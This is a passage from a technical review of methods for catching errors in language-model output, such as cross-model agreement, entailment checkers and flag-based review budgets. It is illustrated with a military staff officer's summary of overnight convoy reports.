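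Tan's figure is also low because it excludes errors that the second model repeated in only some samples. It comes from a single pair of models, the second five times as large as the first. Manrique's 87% may be the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, which would usually make it higher than the agreement between pairs. If three of four failing models choose one option and the fourth chooses another, that share is 75%, but only three of the six pairs, or 50%, agree.

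The answer format also affects how often models agree. A four-option question has only three wrong answers, so two models that both guess wrong will often choose the same one. This accounts for most of the difference between Kim's two leaderboards. Their agreement rates of 60% and 42% become 0.40 and 0.34 when expressed as a share of the agreement possible above chance. Models can also favor the same letters. Ding found that two GPT-4.1 models avoided option D even after the options were shuffled.

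Models have more ways to differ when they write their own answers than when they choose from listed options. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) tested four models from different developers. On 60 competition math problems with whole-number answers, the four never all gave the same wrong answer. They all gave the same wrong answer on 3% of questions in GPQA, the science set that Ding also used, and on 14.3% in MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question. Liu attributes the higher figure to the ten options, but GPQA has only four, so the number of options cannot be the whole reason. The models' majority answer was right on only 37% of the GPQA questions, whereas Ding found that one of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right on 63% of a sample of them. Liu's prompts or scoring may therefore have affected these percentages.

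Most claims in the officer's summary are free text, which favors the lower estimates. But some are in effect multiple-choice, such as whether a unit is friendly or hostile, or whether a bridge is open or closed. On a question with two possible answers, *m* is 100%, so the check will miss any error that both models make.

Some errors that models share come from faults in the tests. Two of the hardest questions in the Colombian set depended on a government resolution that the prompt did not include. If an answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly will appear to share a mistake.

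### Correlated numerical errors

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a mean error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, a Claude model and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and describes the three models as a single oracle with noise. The models gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, whose outcomes were already known. An error was the forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0.

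This measure builds in a high correlation, because both errors contain the same outcome. Imagine two programs that pick each forecast at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Their forecasts have a variance of 1/12. If half of the questions resolve as yes, the outcomes have a variance of 1/4, and the correlation between the programs' errors is

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75.

The two programs share no beliefs, so the correlation of 0.77 is weak evidence that the three models share any. The models were also old by 2026, and their training data may have included some of the outcomes, although removing the cases where this was most likely left the correlation at 0.78.

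Estimates of quantities give better evidence of a shared tendency. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tests 15 small models on *Fermi* questions, which ask for a rough figure that nobody is likely to know exactly. After adjustment for the general effect of a quantity's size, the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. At that correlation, averaging 30 estimates is equivalent to averaging about 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.59), or 1.65, independent ones. Thirty estimates from the same model, with a correlation of 0.91, are equivalent to only about 1.1. Using different models therefore helped, but far less than the number of estimates would suggest. A comparison check can still flag two estimates that are both too high if they differ enough.

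### Majority votes

In the Colombian test, the majority answer of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. A vote among many models would beat any single one if their mistakes were independent. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to identify which one.

Other results depend on what the vote is compared with. Liu tested several methods of choosing among twelve answers that one model had written to each problem. On one set of 30 competition problems, agreement with a panel of different models picked a correct answer 56.7% of the time, while a vote among the twelve answers picked one 36.7% of the time. On GPQA the advantage was small and not statistically significant. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026), a majority vote among models scored 52.2% on average across four small test sets,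 below both the best single model at 55.6% and repeated sampling at 54.6%. A majority vote counts every model equally, so several weaker models can outvote a stronger one. A trained system that weighed the models' answers reached 60.3%.

A reviewer can use disagreement between models as a reason to check an answer, without letting the majority decide, but a large panel disagrees on too many questions. In the Colombian results, Gemini got 29 of the 305 questions wrong, and at least one other model was right on 24 or more of those. Flagging any disagreement among the 15 models would therefore have caught at least 83% of Gemini's errors. But the models split between right and wrong answers on 205 questions, so about two-thirds of the test would have been flagged. Only 12% to 14% of the flags would have been on Gemini's errors, which is little better than the 9.5% a reviewer would expect to find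 by checking its answers at random.

A smaller panel of well-chosen models should do better, but findings on how to choose them conflict. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared somewhat more errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which tests models as judges of other models' answers, finds about as much correlation between models from different companies as between models from the same company. The most useful mixture in that study combined leading commercial models with open ones. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. Similarity in meaning between two models' answers barely predicted how many errors they shared. A better predictor was a measure based on how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to their texts. By that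 measure, agreement on errors, corrected for chance, was about half as high among the least similar pairs as among the most similar.

### One model reviewing twice, or two models once each

Officers may prefer to ask a second model to review a whole document and list its errors. The model that wrote the document can also do this, in a new session without the earlier conversation. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared the two approaches on 30 documents (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each contained five planted errors, for a total of 150.

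Two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 of the errors, or 42.7%. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85, or 56.7%, a statistically significant difference. The two models found partly different errors. Of the 85, both found 35, Claude alone found 21, and GPT-5.4 alone found 29.

But GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in a single review, as many as Claude found in two, so its advantage could come from being a better reviewer rather than a different one. In the fairest test of this, on 29 of the documents, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference small enough to be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The experiment does not separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of using a more capable one.

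The records also have gaps. Song, the only author, reused Claude reviews from earlier work, and the files do not include the model's raw output. Song excluded one set of reviews, which was not used in the main comparison, because most of its findings also appeared word for word in the script that created the files. The headline result comes from one of the better pairings. Across the repeated runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%.

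A program matched the findings to the planted errors, partly by comparing Korean keywords, and nobody checked the results by hand. Twenty of the 30 Claude reviews in the first run were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors Claude found.

Planted errors also do not test the main reason for using a second model. Claude inserted these errors on instruction, so they are not necessarily mistakes that it would make by itself or fail to recognize. The experiment measures how well the models spot defects in a text, and even the mixed pair missed 65 of the 150. It does not measure how often GPT-5.4 would accept a false claim that Claude consistently states as fact.

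## Tests of claims against their sources

An entailment check can expose an error that every model makes, because it compares a claim with a document instead of another model's answer. Models still make many errors when they are given the document. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard from the company Vectara, which tests how models summarize a supplied text. Hallucination rates ranged from 6.5% to 19.2% across the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

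Suppose that two of the staff officer's forty overnight reports contain these entries:

- Report 12: "0410. Patrol counted fourteen trucks, logged as convoy K7, crossing the north bridge. A local driver said they might be carrying ammunition."
- Report 27: "0555. Drone saw convoy K7 enter the quarry. Seven vehicles were already there."

The model's summary combines them into one sentence: "Fourteen trucks carrying ammunition crossed the north bridge at 0410 and reached the quarry by 0600, doubling the number of vehicles there."

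A typical check splits the sentence into claims and searches the reports for passages about each one. It then judges whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and combines these judgments into a flag or a pass. A perfect check would reach these results:

| Claim | Evidence | Correct judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Fourteen trucks crossed the north bridge at 0410. | Report 12 | Supported |
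| The trucks were carrying ammunition. | Report 12, where a driver said they might be | Not supported |
| The same trucks reached the quarry by 0600. | Reports 12 and 27 together | Supported |
| Their arrival doubled the number of vehicles at the quarry. | Reports 12 and 27, plus arithmetic | Contradicted: 7 became 21, three times as many |

### Splitting the text into claims

FActScore, a 2023 method, breaks a long text such as a biography into single facts and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. Later work has kept this approach. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) uses a program to split a text into sentences and a language model, given a few worked examples, to split each sentence into claims.

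Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, used a more careful procedure to build JSFactCheckBench, a set of 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. After splitting each sentence, a model replaces pronouns and incomplete names, restores relations of time, cause and comparison, and adds any context the claim depends on. It then rewrites claims that are too vague to verify.

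These repairs matter because the later steps check each claim by itself. If the splitter writes "Trucks reached the quarry by 0600", a report that other trucks arrived by then would support it. If it writes "They doubled the number there", nobody can tell who "they" are. And if it leaves out the doubling, no later step will check that claim.

Even this procedure left claims that annotators could not check. Twenty were too garbled to interpret, and 175 were opinions or other statements that are neither true nor false. Together they made up about 10% of the total, although some of these problems came from the original answers.

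Smaller checkers seem to need claims that are split carefully enough to make sense alone, even when the prompt includes the full answer. Niwa and colleagues added the original question and full answer to the prompt. This had comparatively little effect on two commercial models, but four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters did much worse. One of them labelled 54% of claims as supported without the surrounding answer and 93% with it, despite an instruction to judge only the one claim.

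### Finding the passages

Programs usually rank passages by similarity of meaning, shared words or both. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, gave each sentence of a source the score

*R* = 0.9*S* + 0.1*B*,

where *S* measures how close the sentence is in meaning to the claim and *B* how many words they share, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested it on 166 scientific claims whose evidence annotators had already marked. A marked sentence ranked first for 56% of the claims and in the top five for 94%.

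The officer should expect a lower success rate. The researchers chose the weights on the same 166 claims, and each source was a single abstract instead of forty reports. They also counted a search as successful if it found any one marked sentence, but the quarry claim needs two reports. A search should easily find Report 27, which mentions the quarry. It may miss Report 12, which doesn't mention the quarry but is the only report that identifies convoy K7 as the trucks from the bridge. If the search misses Report 12, the check is likely to flag a correct claim.

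The check can also miss an error if the search misses a relevant passage. If a later report corrected the count from fourteen trucks to nine but the search returned only Report 12, the check would accept "fourteen".

Niwa and colleagues measured how much harder the task becomes when a model has to find the evidence itself. They used macro-F1, which combines precision and sensitivity for each possible verdict and then averages over the verdicts. With only the deciding passage in the prompt, six models scored between 0.69 and 0.77. With excerpts from up to ten pages, they scored between 0.46 and 0.71, and the two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, scored highest. Their scores barely fell when they had to choose among pages instead of reading the right one. Supplying a strong model with many passages is therefore probably safer than relying on the top-ranked one.

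### Judging support

MiniCheck (2024) showed that a small model trained on synthetic examples could match GPT-4 at judging whether a passage supports a claim. The model estimates the probability of support, and users commonly accept the claim if that probability is above 50%. Small models are attractive because a long text can need dozens of checks. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, checking all the examples in its benchmark could cost as much as $100 with GPT-4 but as little as $1 with a smaller model.

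LLM-AggreFact is a standard benchmark for these checkers. It combines 11 datasets in which people labeled claims as supported or not supported by a given document. The score is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of unsupported claims the checker catches and the percentage of supported claims it passes. Random guessing would score about 50%. The labels do not separate claims the document contradicts from claims it does not mention, so a high score does not show that a checker can distinguish them.

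| Checker | Parameters | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4, without special training | not given | 75.3 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 7 billion | 77.4 |
| ThinknCheck | 1 billion | 78.1 |
| Clef | 27 billion | 79.0 |
| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 79.5 |
| GauntletScore | three models combined | 79.5 |

Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), in *ThinknCheck*, trained a small model to write a short explanation before its verdict. The model scored slightly higher than MiniCheck-7B with a seventh of the parameters, but its training examples came from the development portion of the benchmark used for the comparison, which may account for the lead. A version without the explanations scored 57.5, and Rao and colleagues credit the reasoning step with the difference. However, that version also scored 21.7 on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, where guessing would score about 50. This suggests that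 something else was wrong with it, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of reasoning.

The two highest scores in the table, as of November 15, 2026, are statistically indistinguishable. Hobbs and Hinson, who work for the company Genstrata, tested their own system, GauntletScore. Two fast models from different providers read every claim. A slower third model also reads the claim unless both are confident that the source supports it. Evidence against a claim counts only when two models agree.

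The combination scored about two points higher than either fast model alone. But on a sample of 2,992 claims, the slower model alone scored 79.6 and the full system scored 80.0, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The system had its largest advantage on summaries of full-length news articles, where it scored 76.5 and the next best checker scored 70.1. This part of the benchmark is probably the closest to the officer's task, though it contains only 558 claims.

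Each fast model caught about 67% of unsupported claims and passed about 89% of supported ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims with 50 errors, if all the errors are unsupported claims, such a checker would catch about 34 and miss 16. It would also flag about 105 correct claims, so about one flag in four would mark a real error.

The best score has risen by only about two points since MiniCheck-7B, but the ranking of checkers can change a lot on other material. *InFi-Check* (2026) tested checkers on fine-grained errors, and MiniCheck-7B had a balanced accuracy of 68.4, while DeepSeek-V3.2, a general-purpose model, scored 89.0.

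### Support spread over several passages

To judge the quarry claim, a checker has to combine two reports without assuming anything that isn't in them. *INTEGROUND* (Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested this skill by giving models all or only part of the evidence for a claim and asking whether the evidence was enough.

On EntailmentBank, a set of elementary science claims, GPT-4o was right 97.4% of the time with complete evidence but 34.4% with incomplete evidence. Cheng and colleagues conclude that language models fill gaps in the evidence with information learned in training. A smaller model trained for natural language inference was more cautious, scoring 76.8% with complete evidence and 83.5% with incomplete evidence.

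The 34.4% figure probably overstates the problem. Some of the evidence in EntailmentBank is trivial, such as the statement that a hemisphere of the earth is a kind of place. If the experimenters remove that statement, the evidence is formally incomplete, but a sensible reader would still accept the claim.

On MuSiQue, whose claims link facts from several documents, GPT-4o made the opposite mistake, rejecting about half of the claims even when it had complete evidence. A checker that behaved this way would often flag the correct quarry claim. These models date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

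### Verdicts that survive without the evidence

A checker can also give the right verdict without relying on the passage it cites. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models for a verdict and the sentences that justified it, then deleted those sentences and asked again. A model that relied on the deleted sentences should now answer that there is not enough information.

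On FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, GPT-4o-mini kept 45% of its original accuracy after the first deletion and Llama-3.1-8B kept 56%. A Llama model with standard training for the task kept 89%.

Deng and colleagues attribute much of this to facts the models had memorized. The remaining text may also have contained other valid evidence, or the model may have cited the wrong sentences. The 89% is less surprising given that the standard training included only claims with evidence, so the model had no practice in declining to answer.

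The remedy was to train the model on each claim twice, once with its evidence and once without it, with "not enough information" as the correct answer when the evidence was missing. With this training, the model kept only about 1% of its accuracy after the first deletion. Ordinary accuracy barely fell on FEVER, but on a set of climate claims it fell from 84% with standard training to 75%.

A checker might pass a claim from memory and cite a report that does not support it. This risk is greater for background facts, such as a bridge's load limit or a brigade's usual equipment, than for claims about last night's convoy, which cannot be in the model's memory.

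### Changed numbers and large databases

When a summary gives forty trucks instead of the fourteen in its source, a program can find the mismatch by comparing the numbers in the two texts. GauntletScore includes a rule that does this. The claim that the convoy doubled the number of vehicles is harder to check because neither report gives the total.

Rao and colleagues tested checkers on 2,634 examples based on school math problems. Each problem produced one claim with the right answer and one with a plausible wrong answer. ThinknCheck judged 52.2% correctly and MiniCheck-7B 51.3%, where guessing would give 50%. A version of ThinknCheck with extra training on scientific claims and 398 examples from the same math set reached 61.0%. Larger models are much better at arithmetic, so this weakness mainly affects the small checkers that reduce the computing power needed for checking.

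Checking some claims requires a calculation over far more data than a model can read. For example, if the summary added that this was the largest convoy of the month, the evidence might be in a database of vehicle movements. *CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from 80 real databases, with an average of 4.6 million records behind each claim. The models could not read the records directly, so they had to write database queries and then judge whether the data supported the claim, contradicted it or could not settle it. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

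Of the 30 models, 17 scored below 55%. The best, GPT-5 mini, scored 82.7%. The test included no flagship commercial models, and 14 of the 17 low scores came from open models of at most 32 billion parameters, so the results do not show the limit of current AI.

The best models too rarely answered that the data could not settle a claim. GPT-5 mini recognized 78% of such claims and Claude Haiku 4.5 recognized 68%. Some open models gave this answer far too often. An unjustified "supported" is the more dangerous error for the officer, because it clears a claim without evidence.

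### Hearsay rewritten as fact

The ammunition claim has some basis in Report 12, but the report mentions ammunition only as something a driver said might be true. A checker can easily miss that qualification. Rao and colleagues found a related problem in ThinknCheck, whose most common type of error on LLM-AggreFact was accepting claims because they used the same words as the document.

Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, studied this problem in AI systems that store notes from conversations. In one example, a system is told that someone said Alice was promoted, and it stores the promotion as a fact. Kwon wrote a program that checks whether each note has dropped its source's signs of doubt, attribution, negation, conditions or dates. The program uses word lists, which work well for explicit negation because English has few ways to express it, but less well for doubt and attribution. On annotated text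 that Kwon had not used to build the lists, they found 94% of negations, 66% of expressions of doubt and 49% of attributions.

An alternative to the word lists is to ask a language model whether a note would mislead a reader. On 44 notes from a real extraction program, 20 of them bad, the word lists caught 95% of the bad notes, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 30%, and Claude Sonnet 5 caught 50%. The models often explained that they had accepted a note because it preserved the core fact. On examples that Kwon had worded to avoid the lists, Haiku did better than the lists, 92% to 58%. The samples are small, and Kwon was the only person who labeled the notes.

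The program also raises many false alarms. In a test on machine-written news summaries, it blocked 37.5% of the sentences that all three human annotators considered clean. One reason is that a news summary can often drop "according to" without misleading anyone. Attribution matters more in an intelligence summary, because the commander needs to know whether a patrol counted the trucks or a driver guessed at their cargo. But intelligence summaries also drop routine attributions, as the bridge claim does with "patrol counted", and a strict check might flag those omissions too. None of these studies measured the false-alarm rate on intelligence reports.

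How often this fault occurs also depends on the material. It accounted for 11 of 20 bad notes from conversations that Kwon had deliberately filled with hearsay, but only 2 of 29 from business emails. Most of the other errors in the email notes were invented or wrongly inferred claims. Overnight reports that quote drivers, villagers and prisoners probably resemble the conversations more than the emails.

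### Combining the judgments

If a checker judges each passage separately, a program has to turn several judgments into one. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues took five passages per claim and had an inference model estimate the probability that each passage supported the claim, *e*, or contradicted it, *c*. They weighted these by the search score *R* and computed

P(support) = Σ*Re* / (Σ*Re* + Σ*Rc*).

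The program labeled a claim "supported" if this value was at least 0.52, "contradicted" if it was at most 0.48, and "not enough evidence" if it was in between.

The formula is seriously flawed because it can count a claim as supported when none of the passages is relevant. If the model gives each of the five irrelevant passages a 2% chance of supporting the claim and a 1% chance of contradicting it, P(support) is 0.02 / 0.03, or 0.67, and the program calls the claim supported. "Not enough evidence" was the right answer for half of the 2,035 test claims, but the program could give it only when support and contradiction were almost exactly balanced. The researchers had chosen the threshold using only claims that had evidence.

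This method had a macro-F1 of 0.32, while Qwen3 8B, a language model that read all five passages together, scored 0.79. The gap is due partly to the bad formula and partly to the difficulty of judging passages one at a time. Requiring the two methods to agree before accepting or rejecting a claim lowered Qwen3's score to 0.74, because the weaker method often blocked correct verdicts. A checker that reads the passages together can also connect the two reports about convoy K7.

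A program may combine the results for individual claims into one verdict per sentence, passing a sentence only if all its claims pass. This raises the false alarm rate. If a checker passes 89% of supported claims and its mistakes are independent, it would pass 63% (0.89⁴) of sentences with four supported claims and wrongly flag the other 37%.

### Important claims and faulty labels

Average scores can hide weak performance on the claims that matter most. Niwa and colleagues separated claims that directly answered the user's question from supporting details. All six models were 4 to 12 percentage points less accurate at judging the direct answers than the details, and the gap was statistically significant for three of them. Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 67% of direct answers and 77% of details.

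The two groups had nearly the same mix of true and false claims, so the mix does not explain the gap. The questions came from misleading posts, and the direct answers may have concerned more disputed points. If the same pattern holds for military summaries, a checker would be least reliable on the claim that answers the commander's question.

A more precise check would mark the exact words at fault, such as "carrying ammunition". Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, tested checkers on this task using 6,461 texts from six existing datasets. They measured performance with F1, which is high only if a checker marks most of the faulty words and few others. The best average score was 0.518 out of 1, from a model trained on data from the same collection as about 41% of the benchmark. GPT-5 mini, given only a prompt, scored 0.498 and performed more evenly across tasks.

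GPT-5 mini marked at least part of 74.9% of the 10,066 passages that people had marked as wrong, so part of its low score came from disagreement about where an error began and ended. It missed the other 2,524 completely. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 classify these misses, and it attributed 64% of them to mistakes by the human annotators. If GPT-5.4 was right, about 1,600 of the supposed errors were not errors, and GPT-5 mini found at least part of 89% of the rest.

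That figure is probably too favorable. GPT-5.4 examined only the missed passages, so nobody knows how many of the overlapping ones were also mislabeled. The two models come from the same company and may make the same mistakes, and no expert checked the classifications.

Errors in human labels are still a concern. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues report in *DeepFact* that unassisted specialists with PhD-level knowledge correctly judged only 60.8% of claims with known answers. Those claims came from long research reports and were harder than most. Small differences between the top checkers on a leaderboard may therefore reflect noise in the labels, and an expert who audits a flagged claim may also be wrong.

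### What support does not establish

An entailment check assumes the source is true, so even a perfect check would pass a claim that repeats a patrol's miscount. Restoring the attribution to the ammunition claim does not remove this limit. The report fully supports "A local driver said the trucks might be carrying ammunition", but this shows only that the report records the driver's words, and the driver may have been lying.

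A source can also be correct when written but out of date by the time of the briefing. Report 27 supports the claim that convoy K7 is at the quarry, but the convoy may have left at 0630. In JSFactCheckBench, 46% of the questions had answers that could change over time, so Niwa and colleagues tied every label to a date. An officer can similarly check the time of the supporting report as well as its content.

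The check also misses omissions, because they leave no claim to test. Dropping the word "might" is a partial exception, because the ammunition claim remains and can be compared with the report.

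## How many errors a limited review can catch

How much an imperfect check helps depends on how many claims a reviewer has time to examine and on what the reviewer would have done without it. Simple arithmetic shows both effects, and several studies have measured how many real errors a limited review could catch with the help of a check.

### Checking flagged claims first

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A batch of summaries contains 200 claims, of which 10 are wrong. An automated check has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.15, so it flags 7 of the wrong claims and about 29 of the 190 correct ones, or about 36 in all. A reviewer has time to review 50 claims thoroughly, and a thorough review always catches any error in a claim.

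A reviewer who checks 50 claims at random will find 2.5 errors on average. If the reviewer starts with the flagged claims instead, they can check all 36 and find 7 errors. They then use the remaining 14 or so checks on unflagged claims, few of which are wrong, and find another 0.3. The total is 7.3 errors, almost three times as many as with random selection.

| Claims checked | Errors found, random order | Errors found, flagged claims first |
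|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 8.2 |
| 200 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The reviewer finds an error in about 20% of checks while flagged items remain, compared with 5% when checking in random order. Further checks add much less after that, and a reviewer who makes 100 checks instead of 50 finds only 0.9 more errors.

Even a weak check helps this reviewer. With a sensitivity of only 0.3 and the same false-alarm rate, the reviewer would find 3.8 errors by taking flagged claims first, more than 2.5. Any check whose sensitivity exceeds its false-alarm rate does better than picking at random.

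### A reviewer who would otherwise skim

Another reviewer might use the same time to skim all 200 claims. Let *d*₀ be the share of the errors that this reviewer catches by skimming. Once the claims carry flags, the reviewer reads the flagged ones closely and hurries through the rest, catching a share *d*_F of the flagged errors and a share *d*_U of the unflagged ones. With sensitivity *s*,

share caught with flags = *s* × *d*_F + (1 − *s*) × *d*_U.

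Flags do harm when this is less than *d*₀. As long as *d*_F is larger than *d*_U, that happens when

*s* < (*d*₀ − *d*_U) / (*d*_F − *d*_U).

Suppose there are 10 errors, and the reviewer catches half of them by skimming without flags. With flags, the reviewer catches 90% of the flagged errors and 10% of the unflagged ones. The break-even sensitivity is (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5. At a sensitivity of 0.7, the flags raise the number of errors caught from 5 to 6.6. At 0.3, they lower it to 3.4, because the reviewer catches 2.7 of the 3 flagged errors but only 0.7 of the 7 unflagged ones.

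The same weak check therefore raises the number of errors caught from 2.5 to 3.8 for a reviewer who would otherwise have picked claims at random, but lowers it from 5 to 3.4 for one who would have skimmed everything. A study that compares flags only with random selection cannot detect this drop.

The result depends strongly on *d*_U. If flags barely changed how people read the other claims, and *d*_U were 0.4, the break-even sensitivity would fall to 0.2. If *d*_U stayed at 0.5, flags could not reduce the number of errors caught. Only experiments with people, which later sections describe, can measure the real values.

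False alarms do not appear in the formula, but they take up reviewers' time. A check that raises twice as many false alarms leaves less time for each claim, flagged or not, so both *d*_F and *d*_U are likely to fall. Close reading of the flagged claims also adds little if the check mostly flags errors that a skimming reviewer would have noticed anyway.

### Tests that replay real outputs

To measure how much a check improves on random selection, researchers take outputs whose errors are already known, rank them by the check's score, and count the errors in a fixed number of outputs from the top of the list. These tests assume that a reviewer recognizes every error in those outputs, so the count is an upper limit on what a reviewer would catch.

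In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on about 6,100 questions that require a calculation from a company's financial filings. An answer counted as confident if eight further samples all agreed with it. Between 5% and 19% of all answers were confident and wrong, depending on the model.

Wang then ranked the answers in several ways. Some rankings used signals from the output, such as word probabilities or the model's own judgment of whether its answer was true. Others used probes of the model's internal activations. The table gives the share of errors that reviewers would catch with each ranking if they checked only the 20% of answers ranked most likely to be wrong. Random selection would catch 20% of the errors.

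| Model | All errors: model's own judgment | All errors: probe | Confident errors: model's own judgment | Confident errors: probe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 8B | 37% | 45% | 23% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 38% | 7% | 26% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 44% | 22% | 33% |

Across all the versions Wang tried, output signals caught 7% to 25% of the confident errors and probes caught 26% to 40%. The output signals were little better than random selection at finding these errors, and for Llama they were much worse. They ranked hesitant answers first, so the reviewer used up the budget before reaching the confident ones.

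But probes need new training for each kind of task. When Wang trained a probe on one set of financial questions and tested it on another, its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16 and was usually lower than that of the output signals.

#### Similar AUROC, different catches

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, proved an identity that explains why AUROC is a poor guide to a small review. If *b* is the base rate, then

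average share of errors caught = *b*/2 + (1 − *b*) × AUROC,

where the average runs over every possible budget from 0% to 100%. A budget of 80% counts as much as one of 5%, although few offices could review 80% of what a model writes.

In their tests on math problems, Qwen2.5 7B's own judgment of its answers had an AUROC of 0.87 and a probe had 0.86, a difference that could be due to chance. At a review budget of 5%, however, the probe caught 40% of the errors, compared with 31% for the model's judgment. Across six combinations of model and question set, the probe caught 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than the model's judgment at this budget.

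A large gain in errors caught can still be a small change in what reaches the user. For a review budget *m* that catches a share *R* of the errors, the error rate among the unreviewed answers is

*b*(1 − *R*) / (1 − *m*).

Gemma 3 12B got only 6.1% of the easier math problems wrong. With 5% of answers reviewed, the probe raised the share of errors caught from 26% to 49%, but the error rate among unreviewed answers fell only from about 4.7% to 3.3%.

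The review budget also limits how many errors any ranking can catch. Llama 3.1 8B got 49% of the harder problems wrong, so reviewing 5% of its answers could catch at most about 10% of its errors. The probe caught 10.1%, a small share even though nearly every answer it selected was wrong.

#### Three comments per paper

*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) checked comments from peer reviews against the papers under review. In one set, on papers about language processing, 4.8% of the comments misstated what the paper said, which is close to the base rate in the 200-claim example. People wrote some of the comments and AI systems wrote the others.

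PremiseCheck has a language model rewrite each comment as explicit statements, without seeing the paper. A cheaper model then estimates whether each statement is true according to the paper, and the comment gets the score of its least likely statement. Reading the three lowest-scoring comments on each paper found an error in 40% of the papers that had one. When GPT-5.5 read the paper and scored all the comments, the figure was 29%, although the two methods had almost the same AUROC, 0.69 and 0.68.

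In the other 60% of these papers, all three checks went to correct comments. Song and colleagues examined a sample of the false alarms and traced 58% of them to the rewriting step, which had added to the comment, made it vaguer or changed its subject. A reviewer who sees only the rewritten statement could reject a comment for a claim that wasn't in it.

Some checks are barely better than guessing at finding errors in peer reviews. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into peer reviews and tested four existing checkers, including some based on entailment. On whole reviews, the correlation between each checker's verdicts and the truth was at most 0.03, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A large language model given a few worked examples and passages from the reviewed paper did much better on single sentences, at 0.61.

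Random flags don't help a reviewer who would otherwise have picked claims at random, and they could lead one who would otherwise have skimmed to catch far fewer errors. If random flags covered 15% of the 200 claims and the skimming reviewer trusted them as in the earlier example, that reviewer would catch 2.2 errors instead of 5.

### What audits of flags find

A checker can flag more claims than reviewers have time to read. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares an entailment checker with human labels on 6,921 claims, 1,206 of them unsupported. The checker had a good AUROC of 0.88, but at its normal cutoff it flagged 2,584 claims, of which only 1,035 were unsupported.

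A reviewer with time to check 20% of the claims would get through about half of these flags. Checking them in random order would catch about 46% of the errors. Sorting them by score should catch more, so a tool that shows only "flagged" or "not flagged" hides the scores that a busy reviewer needs.

The type of flag can also help a reviewer decide what to check first. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports on AI systems that look for errors in scientific papers. On papers without planted errors, a panel judged 3% of the leading systems' flags on general issues to be clearly false. For flags on mathematics, the figure was 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A reviewer whose system has similar rates could check the mathematical flags last, unless a mathematical error would do much more harm.

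The most detailed audit comes from medicine. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions from memory and had a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, compare each claim in the answers with passages from European treatment guidelines. They tried four ways of searching the guidelines, ran each three times and examined all 606 flags by hand.

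| What the flagged claim turned out to be | Flags | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| A true fabrication, contradicting the guidelines | 284 | 47% |
| Consistent with the guidelines, flagged by mistake | 235 | 39% |
| Correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| Taken from a different edition of the guidelines | 37 | 6% |

Many of these flags marked the same claim in different runs. Counting each claim once leaves 160 claims, and 59 (37%) of them were fabrications. That is closer to the precision a reviewer would experience. A physician confirmed the fabrications, but the researchers relied more on their own reading to count the checker's mistakes.

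The checker's results also varied between runs. A single run found 36% to 41% of the 59 fabrications, and three runs together found 71% to 80%. Under the earlier assumptions about the skimming reviewer, where the break-even was 50%, flags from one run would do harm and flags from three would help. These percentages overstate the checker's detection rate, because the 59 include only fabrications that at least one run flagged. Extra runs also add false alarms.

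The system then rewrote the flagged claims automatically, which shows the effect of accepting every flag without review. Of the 75 correct claims that the checker had flagged by mistake, 15 were wrong after the rewriting. The rewriting still removed far more errors than it added, but it had introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors that the checker flagged in the final answers.

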